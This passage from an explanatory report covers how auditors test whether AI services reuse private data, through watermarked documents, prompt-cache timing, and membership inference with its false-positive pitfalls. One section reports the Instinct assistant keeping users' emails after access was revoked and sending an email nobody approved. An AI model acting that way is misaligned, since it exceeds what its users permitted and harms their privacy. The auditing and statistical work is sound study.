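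*Ward* (2024) plants a statistical signal instead of a false fact. Before releasing the documents, the owner has a language model reword them so that they contain slightly more "green" words than usual. A secret key determines which words count as green at each point in the text. The owner later asks the suspect system a question about each document and counts the green words across all the answers.

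A faint signal across many answers is enough, even if no single answer looks suspicious. If half of all words are green by chance, a hundred answers of 300 words each should contain about 15,000 green words out of 30,000. A count of 15,300 is only 51%, but its p-value is about 0.03%. The owner must not quote the reworded documents in the questions, however, because the system could then pick up green words from the questions.

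This test gives a p-value for the claim that the owner's documents are *not* in the database, which matters because a false accusation can ruin a company's reputation. But researchers define false positives differently. *Protection Is Not One Event* warns that *Ward*'s detector starts to give false positives when the database contains only 20% of the marked documents. *Who Stole Your Data?* (2025) counts a detection as a false positive only if the database contains none of them. A company that holds a fifth of a publisher's marked articles has used the publisher's work, so the detection is correct. The accusation would be false only if the publisher claimed that the company had copied everything.

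The tests can also miss a document that is in the database. In the experiments in *Who Stole Your Data?*, the model received three documents for each question, a typical number. A planted document that always ranks fourth in the search will never affect an answer.

### Shared caches and response times

A system can also use one customer's prompt to serve another without changing the answer. Processing a long prompt takes time, so many providers save the intermediate results in a *prompt cache*. When a later prompt starts with the same text, the provider reuses the saved results and the answer begins sooner. If all customers share one cache, a fast response can reveal that somebody else recently sent the same text.

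Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, turned this into a test. Their null hypothesis was that a prompt from one account does not affect later response times for another account. They used prompts of 5,000 random letters, which no other customer would send. The first account sent a prompt between one and 25 times, since a provider may have several servers with separate caches. The second account then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending, and the researchers measured how long the first piece of the answer took to arrive. For comparison, they timed new random prompts. They collected 250 measurements of each kind in random order. Each measurement needed a fresh prompt, because the second account's own request could put the text in the cache.

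They compared the two sets with a one-sided *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test*. For every possible time limit, this test takes the share of repeated prompts that got a response within the limit and subtracts the share of new prompts that did. The test statistic D is the largest such difference. With 250 measurements in each set, the p-value is approximately

p ≈ exp(−250 D²)

If 60% of the repeated prompts and 20% of the new ones got a response within 0.3 seconds, D would be at least 0.4 and the p-value at most about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. Gu and colleagues reported caching only if the p-value was below 10⁻⁸, which requires a D of about 0.27 or more and makes a false accusation by chance extremely unlikely. They used an even stricter threshold when they ran several tests on one service. A test cost less than $9 on the chat services they audited.

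Gu and colleagues tested 17 providers in September and October 2024 and found caching at eight. Seven of these shared a cache between unrelated customers for at least one model. The seven included Perplexity, Microsoft's Azure and OpenAI. OpenAI's affected model converts text into numbers for search. The researchers told the providers before publishing, and at least five made changes, such as ending the sharing or updating their documentation, so the findings may be out of date.

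For Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the test showed that colleagues in one organisation shared a cache but separate organisations did not, which matched both companies' documentation. The test failed to detect the cache that DeepSeek openly used. Response times showed no significant difference, even though DeepSeek's own responses confirmed that the repeated prompts were coming from the cache. A provider that passes this test may still have a cache, and could even hide it deliberately by delaying the fast responses.

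A shared cache doesn't let customers read each other's prompts. Gu and colleagues tried and failed to reconstruct a prompt piece by piece, because a single wrong guess prevents a match. The risk is greater when someone already knows most of the text, as with a standard form that has one blank for a diagnosis. Whether caching breaks a promise depends on the promise's wording, since a provider may allow temporary caching even under zero data retention, as OpenAI does.

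### The Instinct reports

In August 2026 testers of Instinct, an AI assistant from Spear Street Technology, complained about how it handled their email. One of them, the product founder Claire Vo, disconnected it from her Google account at 11 a.m. and received a summary of her inbox at 2 p.m. The OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, states that the assistant "continued accessing inboxes after access was revoked". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1675* (2026) describes the episode more cautiously. Instinct had kept copies of Vo's emails, and the most recent copy was of an email from before she disconnected.

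The second account fits the evidence better. *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (The AI Downside, 2026) reports that when Vo asked the assistant, it replied that it had stored the emails in plain text for later searches. An assistant's statement about itself is weak evidence, but Zeeb's *Official Instinct Breakdown* (2026) adds that Vo found the full text of messages when she exported her data. Zeeb writes for a competitor, Vellum, though anyone with an Instinct account could check this kind of claim. The date of the last stored email also suggests that Instinct had stopped reading the mailbox, if new mail had arrived during those three hours.

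Keeping the copies did not necessarily break a promise. Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026), which the company revised on 26 August, treats revoking Google access and deleting data already collected as separate steps. Another tester, Peter Yang, said Instinct would not delete his Gmail records until the company added a tool for it.

A controlled version could distinguish continued access from stored copies. The auditor would create several dozen accounts and connect each to its own mailbox. Each email sent to these mailboxes would contain a different invented fact, such as the name of a hotel that doesn't exist. After a few days the auditor would disconnect most of the mailboxes and leave the rest connected, to confirm that the assistant can find such facts. The auditor would also use the deletion tool on some of the disconnected accounts. The auditor would then send one more email to every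 mailbox, wait a day and ask each assistant about all the invented facts.

| Hotel that the assistant names after disconnection | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| From an email sent before disconnection | Instinct kept a copy |
| The same, in an account that used the deletion tool | The deletion was incomplete |
| From an email sent after disconnection | Instinct can still read the mailbox |

The auditor would have to make sure the assistant could not get the same facts another way. Instinct's terms allow it to receive screen captures, so nobody should open the planted emails on a device that runs the app. Nobody should mention the hotels in a chat before the final questions, because the assistant could draw on the conversation instead of the email.

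One correct hotel name would be strong evidence that Instinct can still read a disconnected mailbox, but a test that produced no correct names would be harder to interpret. If Instinct could still read one in ten disconnected mailboxes and always answered correctly from them, a test of thirty disconnected accounts would miss this about 4% of the time, and a test of ten would miss it about 35% of the time.

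## Can a model's answers reveal that a message was in its training data?

Instinct kept Vo's emails as searchable text, so a planted hotel name could reappear word for word. Training a model on the same emails only shifts its weights slightly, usually without storing a copy of the text. An auditor also cannot remove one message from a trained model to run a paired test. The auditor can measure how well the model predicts the message, and judge whether it does so better than it would if it had not trained on it. This is *membership inference*, estimating from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Researchers call texts in the training data *members* and all other texts *non-members*.

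### The trace that training leaves

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. During training, a program adjusts the model's weights to make the token that actually comes next more probable. Texts in the training data therefore tend to get higher probabilities than similar texts outside it.

The probability of a whole email is a product of hundreds of small numbers, so researchers use logarithms. A token's *log-probability* is the natural logarithm of its probability. The *loss* of a text x with n tokens is the average log-probability with the sign reversed:

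ℓ(x) = −(1/n) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability the model assigns to token t given the preceding tokens. Suppose the model assigns three tokens of Maria's email the probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02. Their log-probabilities are −0.69, −2.30 and −3.91, so the loss is 2.3. If training raises the probabilities to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.05, the loss falls to 1.7.

The simplest test classifies a text as part of the training data if the model's loss on it is below a fixed threshold. This test can be wrong because loss also depends on how predictable the text is. A birthday greeting made of stock phrases has a low loss even in a model that wasn't trained on it, and an email full of surnames and booking codes can have a high loss even after training.

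Several corrections that take little compute are meant to account for how predictable the text is. One divides the loss by the compressed size of the text, since predictable text compresses well. Another, called Min-K%, uses only the least probable tokens in the text, where a surprisingly good prediction is stronger evidence that the model was trained on the text.

### Comparing the model with others that never saw the text

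A stronger test estimates what the loss on this particular text would be with and without training on it. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, call their version the *likelihood-ratio attack*. The auditor trains many *reference models* similar to the suspect model, half with the text in their training data and half without it. The auditor then records each reference model's loss on the text and fits a bell curve to each half. If ℓ is the suspect model's loss on the text, the test computes

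Λ = p(ℓ | text in the training data) / p(ℓ | text not in the training data)

Λ is the height of the first curve at ℓ divided by the height of the second. A large Λ is evidence that the text was in the training data. If the curves are accurate, no other test based on this loss has more power at the same false positive rate.

Suppose the loss on Maria's email averages 2.8 in the reference models that trained on it and 3.0 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. The suspect model's loss is 2.75. Then

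Λ = exp{[(2.75 − 3.0)² − (2.75 − 2.8)²] / (2 × 0.1²)} = e³ ≈ 20

A loss of 2.75 is thus about twenty times as likely if the email was in the training data as if it was not. An auditor who flags any loss of 2.75 or less would have a false positive rate of 0.6% and a power of 31%. The same threshold would flag a birthday greeting with a loss of 2.0. But if reference models average 2.0 when trained without the greeting and 1.8 when trained with it, Λ is only 0.14, which is evidence that the model did not train on the greeting.

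An outsider can rarely run this test on a large commercial model. The reference models should resemble the suspect model, and training even one model of that size is enormously expensive. Training data that matches the original is also difficult to assemble, as *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out. If the suspected data is private messages, nobody outside the company has the rest of them. Finally, the test needs the model's loss, and many commercial services return only text.

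Auditors can use an existing public model as the reference, but it may have trained on the same text, since most developers collect much of the same web data. This is less likely with a private email, which another company's model probably hasn't trained on. The two models will still differ in many other ways that affect the loss.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Carlini and colleagues showed that a test can look useful but be unable to support an accusation. They trained an image classifier on half of 50,000 pictures and tried to identify that half with the simple loss threshold. The test was right 60% of the time because it could recognise pictures that were not in the training data. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest losses, where the test should be most certain, only 48% were members. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, its power was zero.

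"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" compares two hypothetical tests. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for the rest. The other is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Both are 50.05% accurate overall, but only the first can prove that any particular user's data was in the training set.

The same problem affects the most common summary figure, the *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC gives thresholds that would wrongly flag half of the non-members as much weight as strict ones. An auditor who wants to accuse a company needs to know the test's power, which papers on membership inference call the *true positive rate*, at a low false positive rate, such as 1%.

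### Measured detection rates

The first large evaluation on language models was discouraging. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) applied five tests to the Pythia models, whose training data is public. No test reached an AUC of 0.6, or a power of 3% at a 1% false positive rate, except on computer code from GitHub. They attribute the exception to how they selected the non-members.

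They give two reasons for the poor results. The models had gone through a huge dataset only about once, which leaves little trace of any one text. Texts inside and outside the training data also overlap. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia articles outside the training data appeared somewhere in it, as quotations, stock phrases or repeated facts.

None of the five tests used specially trained reference models, so a stronger method might have succeeded. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by training more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters (weights). They ran the likelihood-ratio attack with 128 reference models for each target. For targets trained for one pass over an amount of data typical for their size, the AUC ranged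 from 0.547 to 0.699. For the largest model, it was 0.553.

The attack found a real signal, but even the strongest signals were unreliable. Half of the texts in the experiment were members. Of the 1,000 texts that looked most like members of one model's training data, 287 were not.

Two studies from 2026 used cleaner comparisons. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used copies of the Pythia models saved partway through training. It counted texts used in training before that point as members and texts used later as non-members. Because the developers had shuffled the data, the two groups did not otherwise differ. Six published tests, none of which used trained reference models, had AUCs of about 0.5. At a 1% false positive rate, they detected between 0.6% and 2.5% of members, so they did little better than random guessing.

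Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came closer to an ideal experiment. They used OLMo 2 1B, a model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published its training data, training order and intermediate versions. They repeated one 50-billion-token stage of its training, replacing a small part of the data with new documents. These came from 7,814 matched pairs, with one document from each pair chosen at random for inclusion. The institute's own model, trained on the same data apart from the replacements, served as an almost perfect reference.

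Training on a document once raised its log-probability by an average of 0.022 per token compared with a paired document left out of training, which made each token about 2% more probable on average. The document used in training gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs, so the effect is real. But at a 1% false positive rate, the test identified only 3.8% of the documents used in training. A refined version that allows for the noise in each document's score identified 8.8%.

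The test could order most pairs correctly and still miss most training documents because the effect of one exposure is small compared with the variation between documents. Training on similar documents also made the model better at predicting the ones left out, so a high score may mean only that the model has seen similar text.

No outsider would have such a good reference model. When Banaei and colleagues instead used a second official training run, with the same data in a different order, the test's power was 3.7%. Without any reference model, it was at most 1.6%.

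Developers of chat assistants train their models further after this stage to make them follow instructions and answer helpfully. Banaei and colleagues put both models through the official version of that process, and 89% of the average effect remained. But individual documents became harder to tell apart, and the AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697.

### Tests that need only text

If a service doesn't reveal log-probabilities, an auditor has to infer them from what the model writes.

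In a *completion test*, the auditor gives the model the beginning of a message and compares the model's continuation with the real one. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes a version that generates many continuations and measures how many word sequences they share with the original. This version works on models that return only text, including closed OpenAI models. If a continuation contains a long random booking code from Maria's email, the model has almost certainly seen that code.

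A failed completion is weak evidence that a text was absent from the training data, because a model can carry a measurable trace of a text without being able to recite it. Hayes and colleagues calculated how hard it would be to extract the training texts that their membership inference attack had identified most confidently. Even for the easiest text, a model given the first 50 tokens would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of producing the next 50.

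In a *multiple-choice test*, the model has to recognise the text instead. In DE-COP, which Duarte and colleagues published in 2024, the model sees a passage with three paraphrases of it and has to pick the original. A model that guessed would be right a quarter of the time, and would get 36 or more right out of 100 only about 1% of the time. However, the model may prefer the original because it reads more naturally than a paraphrase, so the auditor needs to run the same test on passages that the model can't have seen. A model that follows instructions badly may also fail the test on passages it has seen.

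*Repeated sampling* estimates the model's next-word probabilities from its answers. The auditor gives the model the first words of a message, asks for the next word many times, and counts how often the message's actual next word comes up. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (2026) reports that a method of this kind, SimMIA, beat earlier text-only tests by an average of 15.7 points of AUC on a 100-point scale.

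In *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) improved on it. Their method gives partial credit for words close in meaning to the real one, and averages the logarithms of the word probabilities to estimate the log-probability of the whole text. It then repeats the process with known members placed before the text, and again with known non-members, because these tend to affect members and non-members differently. They tested it on 120 members and 120 non-members, each 32 words long, with three commercial models from 2025.

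| Model | AUC | Power at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.910 | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.782 | 36.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.663 | 22.1% |

These results look far better than those on open models, but they probably don't carry over to private messages. The texts come from a benchmark based on Wikipedia. Many other websites copy Wikipedia articles, so a model may have seen each one repeatedly. Such benchmarks also take members from older articles and non-members from newer ones, so the test may partly detect differences in age.

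The method also depends on texts that the auditor already knows were in the training data, called members. On an open model, Niu and colleagues swapped three of the seven known members with three of the seven known non-members, and the AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.49. An auditor who suspects a company of training on private messages has no confirmed members, but Niu and colleagues found that artificial examples worked fairly well, with an AUC of 0.75.

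Sampling is also too imprecise to detect an effect as small as the one Banaei and colleagues measured. Suppose a model gives every word of a 300-word email a probability of 0.3. With ten samples for each word, or 3,000 queries, the estimated loss would typically be off by about 0.028 per token, which is more than the 0.022 effect of a single exposure. Halving the error would take four times as many queries.

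#### "Uncovering the Tells"

*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, November 2026) proposed a test for whole collections of documents that needs fewer resources. The auditor asks the model to predict the next token at some point in a document, then asks again with extracts from three similar documents placed before the text. If the document was not in the training data, the extracts often improve the prediction because they provide information about its subject and style. If the model has memorised parts of the document, the extracts are more likely to disrupt a prediction that was already correct.

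The score is the share of changed predictions that changed for the worse. In a patent text from one small model's training data, the extracts corrected 2 wrong predictions and made 11 correct ones wrong, for a score of 11/13, or 0.85. In a newer patent text that was not in the training data, they corrected 10 and made 1 wrong, for a score of 0.09.

The extracts change the prediction at only about one position in ten, so testing every position wastes most of the queries. Lau and colleagues choose 16 positions in each document from the wording it shares with the extracts. A test of 100 documents then needs at most 3,200 queries.

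In tests on 11 open models from four families (GPT-Neo, Pythia, RWKV-4 and OLMo), the new method separated collections in the training data from newer ones with an average AUC of 0.952 and a power of 89.3% at a 5% false positive rate. On the same collections, a completion test had an AUC of 0.732 and SimMIA 0.674. For single documents, the new method's AUC was only about 0.74. Here too, the non-members were more recent than the members, which may have made the task easier.

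The method gave no clear answer on commercial-scale models. Lau and colleagues tested Kimi-k2.6, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. For the Kimi and DeepSeek models, texts that were very probably in the training data scored close to texts from 2026. The two Claude models mostly replied as assistants instead of continuing the document and produced the right token at only about 1% of positions.

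Two of the causes are likely to get worse. The auditor has to write the start of the model's reply and have the model continue it, which some providers no longer allow on newer models. Better models also predict ordinary text so well without the extracts that adding them changes few predictions for the auditor to count.

### What makes a message easier to detect

Repetition in the training data helps detection most. Banaei and colleagues inserted some scientific papers several times and found that power at a 1% false positive rate was 6% for one copy, 14% for two, 41% for four and 79% for eight. These figures are rough because each level had only about 100 pairs. Hayes and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained models on the full dataset repeatedly. For one model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth.

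An email can appear in training data several times without anyone intending it. If eight people reply to Maria and each reply quotes her message, a company that trains on the thread may train on her words nine times. However, developers often remove duplicates, and Duan and colleagues found that removing them makes it harder to detect whether a message was in the training data.

Detection also depends on the kind of text. Hayes and colleagues found that longer texts and texts with rarer words were more vulnerable. Yet Banaei and colleagues were most successful with short, formulaic posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. When they set a separate threshold for each type of document, they detected 52% of these posts but only 5.5% of scientific papers, at a 1% false positive rate. Training had raised the probability of both by similar amounts, but the posts' scores varied much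 less, so the small rise was easier to detect. This advantage depended on a near-perfect reference model.

#### Fine-tuning and one person's messages

A company may also *fine-tune* a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of the company's own data. Each message then makes up a larger share of the training data, and the model from before fine-tuning is a natural reference for comparison.

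Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, tested whether this reveals whose messages a company used. Their auditor doesn't need the exact messages from the training data, only others by the same person. For m such messages, the score is

T = (1/m) Σ log [p(xᵢ) / p_ref(xᵢ)]

where p(xᵢ) is the probability that the fine-tuned model gives to message i and p_ref(xᵢ) is the probability under the reference model. A high average suggests that the model has learned how this person writes.

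One study fine-tuned a small model on emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron, using half of the 136 senders and holding back the rest. A test of whether a person's emails were in the training data had an AUC of 0.88, and 0.73 when it used only one email per person. But it identified only 4.4% of the senders in the training data at a 1% false positive rate, and 27.9% at 5%. These percentages correspond to 3 and 19 of 68 people, so both are imprecise. On comments by 5,194 Reddit users, each of whom contributed a much smaller share of the data, the AUC was 0.56.

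Repeated text, such as an email signature, makes a person easier to detect. When Kandpal and colleagues added the same ten tokens to every comment by a user, the AUC on Reddit rose from 0.56 to 0.65. Limiting how much each person contributes makes detection harder. Kandpal and colleagues also tested news articles, treating each website as a user and adding a shared phrase. The AUC fell from 0.77 with 100 articles per site to almost chance with five.

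Pooling also works when a model has seen each text only once, because the average effect stays the same as texts are added while the random variation shrinks. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, the average difference within a pair was 0.71 times its standard deviation. For a test with a 5% false positive rate and 80% power, the number of pairs needed is roughly

N ≈ [(1.645 + 0.842) / 0.71]² ≈ 12.3

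where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 80%. Thirteen pairs are therefore enough to show that a model trained on a collection, even though the same test misses 96% of its members individually at a 1% false positive rate.

Thirteen pairs is the best case, and the test needs 87 when the reference is the published version of OLMo from before the final training stage, which is closer to what an outsider might have. In both cases, each suspected message must be paired with one of the same kind that the company certainly did not use, and such a match is rarely available for old emails. An auditor can instead write the pairs in advance and toss a coin to decide which email of each pair to send.

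## Why do membership tests accuse models that never saw the data?

An auditor who tosses a coin before sending each email has a fair comparison. The emails Maria sent last year were not randomized this way, so an auditor testing whether a company trained on them has to compare them with other texts. A poor choice of texts can make an innocent company look guilty. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that outsiders cannot avoid this problem when they test a large commercial model.

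### What a proof would need

Suppose Maria wants to convince a judge that a company trained its model on her email. Zhang and colleagues start from the premise that a suspicious score is not enough. She must also put a low upper limit on the test's false positive rate, which is how often it flags models that did not train on the email. She needs this rate even in civil court, where the question is usually only whether a claim is more likely than not. If a test flags 5% of the models that trained on an email, a flag is strong evidence when the false positive rate is 0.01% and no evidence when it is also 5%.

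The argument then turns to what this rate measures. Suppose the company had the email x in its dataset D and tossed a coin to decide whether to delete it before training. The false positive rate is

FPR = P(T(f, x) is in the range that the test flags | f trained on D without x)

where f is the model and T is the test's score. Training is partly random, so the same data can produce slightly different models, and the rate is a share of those models. To measure it, Maria would have to train many models on everything the company used except her email.

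She can't do this because the company keeps its data and methods secret and training a large model is too expensive. Outsiders can rarely train reference models for the same reasons, but these obstacles are not inevitable. Banaei and colleagues could compare two models that differed only in a small part of their training data because the Allen Institute for AI publishes its data and training order. A company could make the same comparison for its own model. But an outsider auditing one of today's commercial models can't measure the rate directly, so the dispute is about whether anything can replace the missing models.

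### Substitutes for the missing models

The most common substitute is to run the test on texts that the company could not have used, such as articles published after it finished collecting data, and count how many the test flags. This measures how often the test flags different texts on one model, but Maria needs to know how often it would flag her email across many models that never saw it. Zhang and colleagues show with an invented example that these rates can differ. Suppose that models trained without Maria's email give it a loss of 0 half the time and 1 otherwise, by luck, and give every later text a loss of 1. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 would wrongly flag her email on half of these models, but its false positive rate on later texts would be zero. Real losses rarely vary this sharply, and independent luck would average out over a large collection of emails. A bigger problem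 in practice is that later texts differ from earlier ones in subject and wording.

Some researchers reduce that difference by taking the suspected texts from just before the company stopped collecting data and the comparison texts from just after. This doesn't help someone whose texts are several years old. The dates are also unreliable. OpenAI acknowledges that its training data may include material from after the official cutoff, and a company may have last copied a particular website long before the cutoff. Both errors make the suspected and comparison texts more alike, which mostly hides real use, so the method's main weakness is that it seldom detects anything.

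An author can also test a model by comparing how predictable it finds a published text and its unpublished drafts. The model may find the final version more predictable because it is more polished. Publication also changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still find "Harry Potter" far more predictable, because Wikipedia has many articles about him. Rowling would then wrongly accuse a company that had removed her books from the training data.

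This objection is weaker for private messages, since few people write about Maria's email on the web. If the email contains something random, such as a booking code, an auditor can compare the real code with others that were equally likely. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to random identifiers that already occur in training data, and tests with a known false positive rate also rely on it. Most of an email isn't random, though, so for ordinary sentences the auditor still has to look for similar texts.

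### Telling the texts apart without the model

Suppose an auditor suspects that a company trained a model on private messages from 2025. The auditor compares how well the model predicts those messages with how well it predicts messages from 2026, sent after its release. The older messages mention films, prices and politicians that also appeared in the news articles the model trained on, while the newer ones mention things that happened after training. The model will probably predict the older messages better even if the company never trained on private messages. Collecting more messages would only make the misleading p-value smaller.

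The auditor can check for this problem by trying to separate the two sets of texts without using the model at all. If the sets are comparable, the attempt should do no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.5. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, applied this check to eight published benchmarks for membership inference. On all eight, their "blind" methods beat the best published result from a test that did use a model. Six of the comparisons were:

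| Benchmark | Measure | Best test using a model | Blind method |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia) | Power at a 5% false positive rate | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Gutenberg (books) | Power at a 1% false positive rate | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| arXiv papers, all earlier ones against one month | Power at a 1% false positive rate | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| LAION-MI (captioned images) | Power at a 1% false positive rate | 2.5% | 8.9% |
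| arXiv papers, adjacent months | Power at a 1% false positive rate | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| BookMIA (books) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |

WikiMIA takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. Das and colleagues first looked for dates in each text and guessed "member" if none was later than 2022. This found 52.3% of members at a 5% false positive rate. A classifier based on which words each text contained raised this to 94.7%. For the arXiv papers, they guessed "member" if a paper cited nothing from 2022 or later, which found 10.6% of members with no false positives.

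Careful matching did not remove the problem. The captions in LAION-MI were chosen to be hard to tell apart on average, but a few unusual ones were still easy to identify. Even papers written just a month apart differed. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4", a model released that March, or a label for submissions to a conference with a March deadline.

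Researchers later found the same weakness in image benchmarks. On a benchmark of Flickr photographs, a classifier that used only the pictures' appearance and had no access to any model reached an AUC of about 0.986.

These results show that a high score on such a benchmark could come from detecting the age of a text instead of its use in training. They don't show that the published tests relied on dates or vocabulary. Das and colleagues' word classifiers had an advantage because they learned from labelled examples of both sets, which many membership tests don't need.

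Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, measured how much of a test's apparent success can come from a difference between the texts it compares. They fine-tuned a small language model on half of the titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration. A test that compared these with titles from the second Trump administration had an AUC above 0.95. When they compared them with the other half of the Biden titles instead, the AUC was about 0.6. The model and the test were the same, so most of the apparent detection came from the difference between the two administrations' titles.

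Newer benchmarks are designed to prevent this. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) matches members and non-members on text quality, date and wording, and includes a deliberately mismatched version for comparison. An auditor testing real suspected messages should at least run a blind baseline first and distrust the membership test if the baseline succeeds. A baseline that fails is only mildly reassuring, because a large language model may respond to differences that counting words doesn't reveal.

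### Similar texts and quotations

A model can also predict a message unusually well because it trained on similar text. Banaei and colleagues found that training on other scientific papers raised the log-probability of papers they had left out by 0.042 per token, almost twice the 0.023 that a paper gained from being included. An auditor who compared the model with an earlier version and treated every gain as evidence that the model had trained on that paper would accuse the company of using papers it had left out.

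Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, studied this effect in image classifiers. They took the training images that a test flagged most confidently, and searched a public dataset for unused images that the classifier processed in a similar way. In one experiment, a test's false positive rate was 0.003% on ordinary unused images and about 5% on these neighbours, roughly 1,800 times higher. The test still classified most neighbours correctly, but an auditor who told a judge to expect three errors in 100,000 would have been badly wrong about these images. For the likelihood-ratio attack on the same classifier, the rate rose from 0.034% to about 1%.

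Rezaei and Liu conclude that these tests are better at recognising a group of similar examples than at identifying which one the company used. They compare this with forensic science, where DNA analysts calculate the chance of a random match for the relevant population because genetic variants are more common in some groups than in others. Firearms examiners had a false positive rate of 0.02% in studies where the right gun was always among the candidates, but 1.5% in a study where it could be missing. An auditor testing Maria's email should likewise measure the false positive rate on other pregnancy announcements from the same year, not on emails in general.

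Similarity also makes it hard to say whose data a company used. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) describes Alice, who finds that the training data contained a record matching what she knows about Neil. Unless the dataset covers the whole population, the record may belong to someone else with the same characteristics.

A test can correctly detect that a model trained on certain words but misidentify their source when the words have been quoted or reposted elsewhere. If the company trained on Tom's reply, which quotes Maria's email, it did use her private message. But if Maria had also posted the announcement on a public blog, the company could have trained on the same words without using anyone's email. The same problem arises with books. Some authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise their work, but Zhang and colleagues note that a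 model could have learned enough to do this from Wikipedia and other pages about the books.

Stock phrases, such as those in a birthday greeting, also cause false positives unless the auditor corrects for how predictable the phrases are. But no such correction can show whether the suspect model learned Maria's words from her email or her blog.

### Proofs of repudiation

A company can challenge a membership test even when the test is right. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) showed how to construct a *proof of repudiation*, a record of the model's training that does not include the disputed example.

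At each training step, a program takes a batch of examples and changes the model's weights to reduce the loss on that batch. The company keeps a log of the batches and the weights. To deny using an example, it replaces each logged batch that contained the example with another batch that didn't, chosen because it would have changed the weights in almost the same way. Anyone who repeats the logged steps will get nearly the same model, so the original will appear to have been trained without the example.

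Kong and colleagues produced valid proofs for at least 98.8% of the training images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. All of these images had been in the training data. The method failed for unusual examples, which had no good substitutes.

A proof of repudiation shows only that the model could have arisen without the example. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) treats such logs as forgeries that only appear to prove what a model trained on. The substituted batches reproduce each training step only approximately, so the proof's strength depends on how much error the verifier accepts. A verifier could also catch the substitution if the company had to fix the order of its training data before training began. The experiments used small image classifiers, whose logs are much easier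 to handle than a large language model's.

The method is still a problem for someone who has only a membership score, because a guilty company can offer the same kind of log as an innocent one, and an outsider has no original record to check it against. Maria's case would be strongest if her email were very unlike everything else in the dataset, because the company would struggle to find a substitute for it.

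### When the company used only a few messages

Even with an accurate false positive rate, most accusations can be false if violations are rare, as with the ten-pair test on 1,000 systems. The problem is worse for single messages. Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 messages, 100 of which the company trained on. If the test catches 5% of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it makes 5 correct accusations and 99 false ones. These rates are realistic, and even generous for an outsider, since Banaei and colleagues did about as well with an almost perfect reference model.

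| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Not used | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 104 | 9,896 | 10,000 |

Only 5 of the 104 flags are right, or just under 5%. In terms of odds,

odds after a flag = odds before × (power / false positive rate) = (1/99) × (5%/1%) = 5/99

A flag multiplies the odds that the company used a message by five, but the starting odds were so low that the company probably didn't use it. The total of 104 flags isn't evidence of a violation either, because the auditor would expect about 100, give or take 10, if the company had used none of the messages.

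The share of flags that are wrong, here about 95%, is called the *false discovery rate*. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) points out that existing tests do not guarantee any limit on this rate, and proposes a test that does. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) says that in auditing, good average performance isn't enough if most of a test's positive findings are unsupported.

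For 95% of the flags in this example to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0027% while the power stayed at 5%. If a test makes no errors on n unused messages, the auditor can be 95% confident only that its false positive rate is below roughly 3/n. To demonstrate a rate of 0.0027%, the auditor would therefore need about 113,000 messages that the company certainly did not use, all comparable to the suspected ones, and the test would have to flag none of them.

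### Membership scores alongside other evidence

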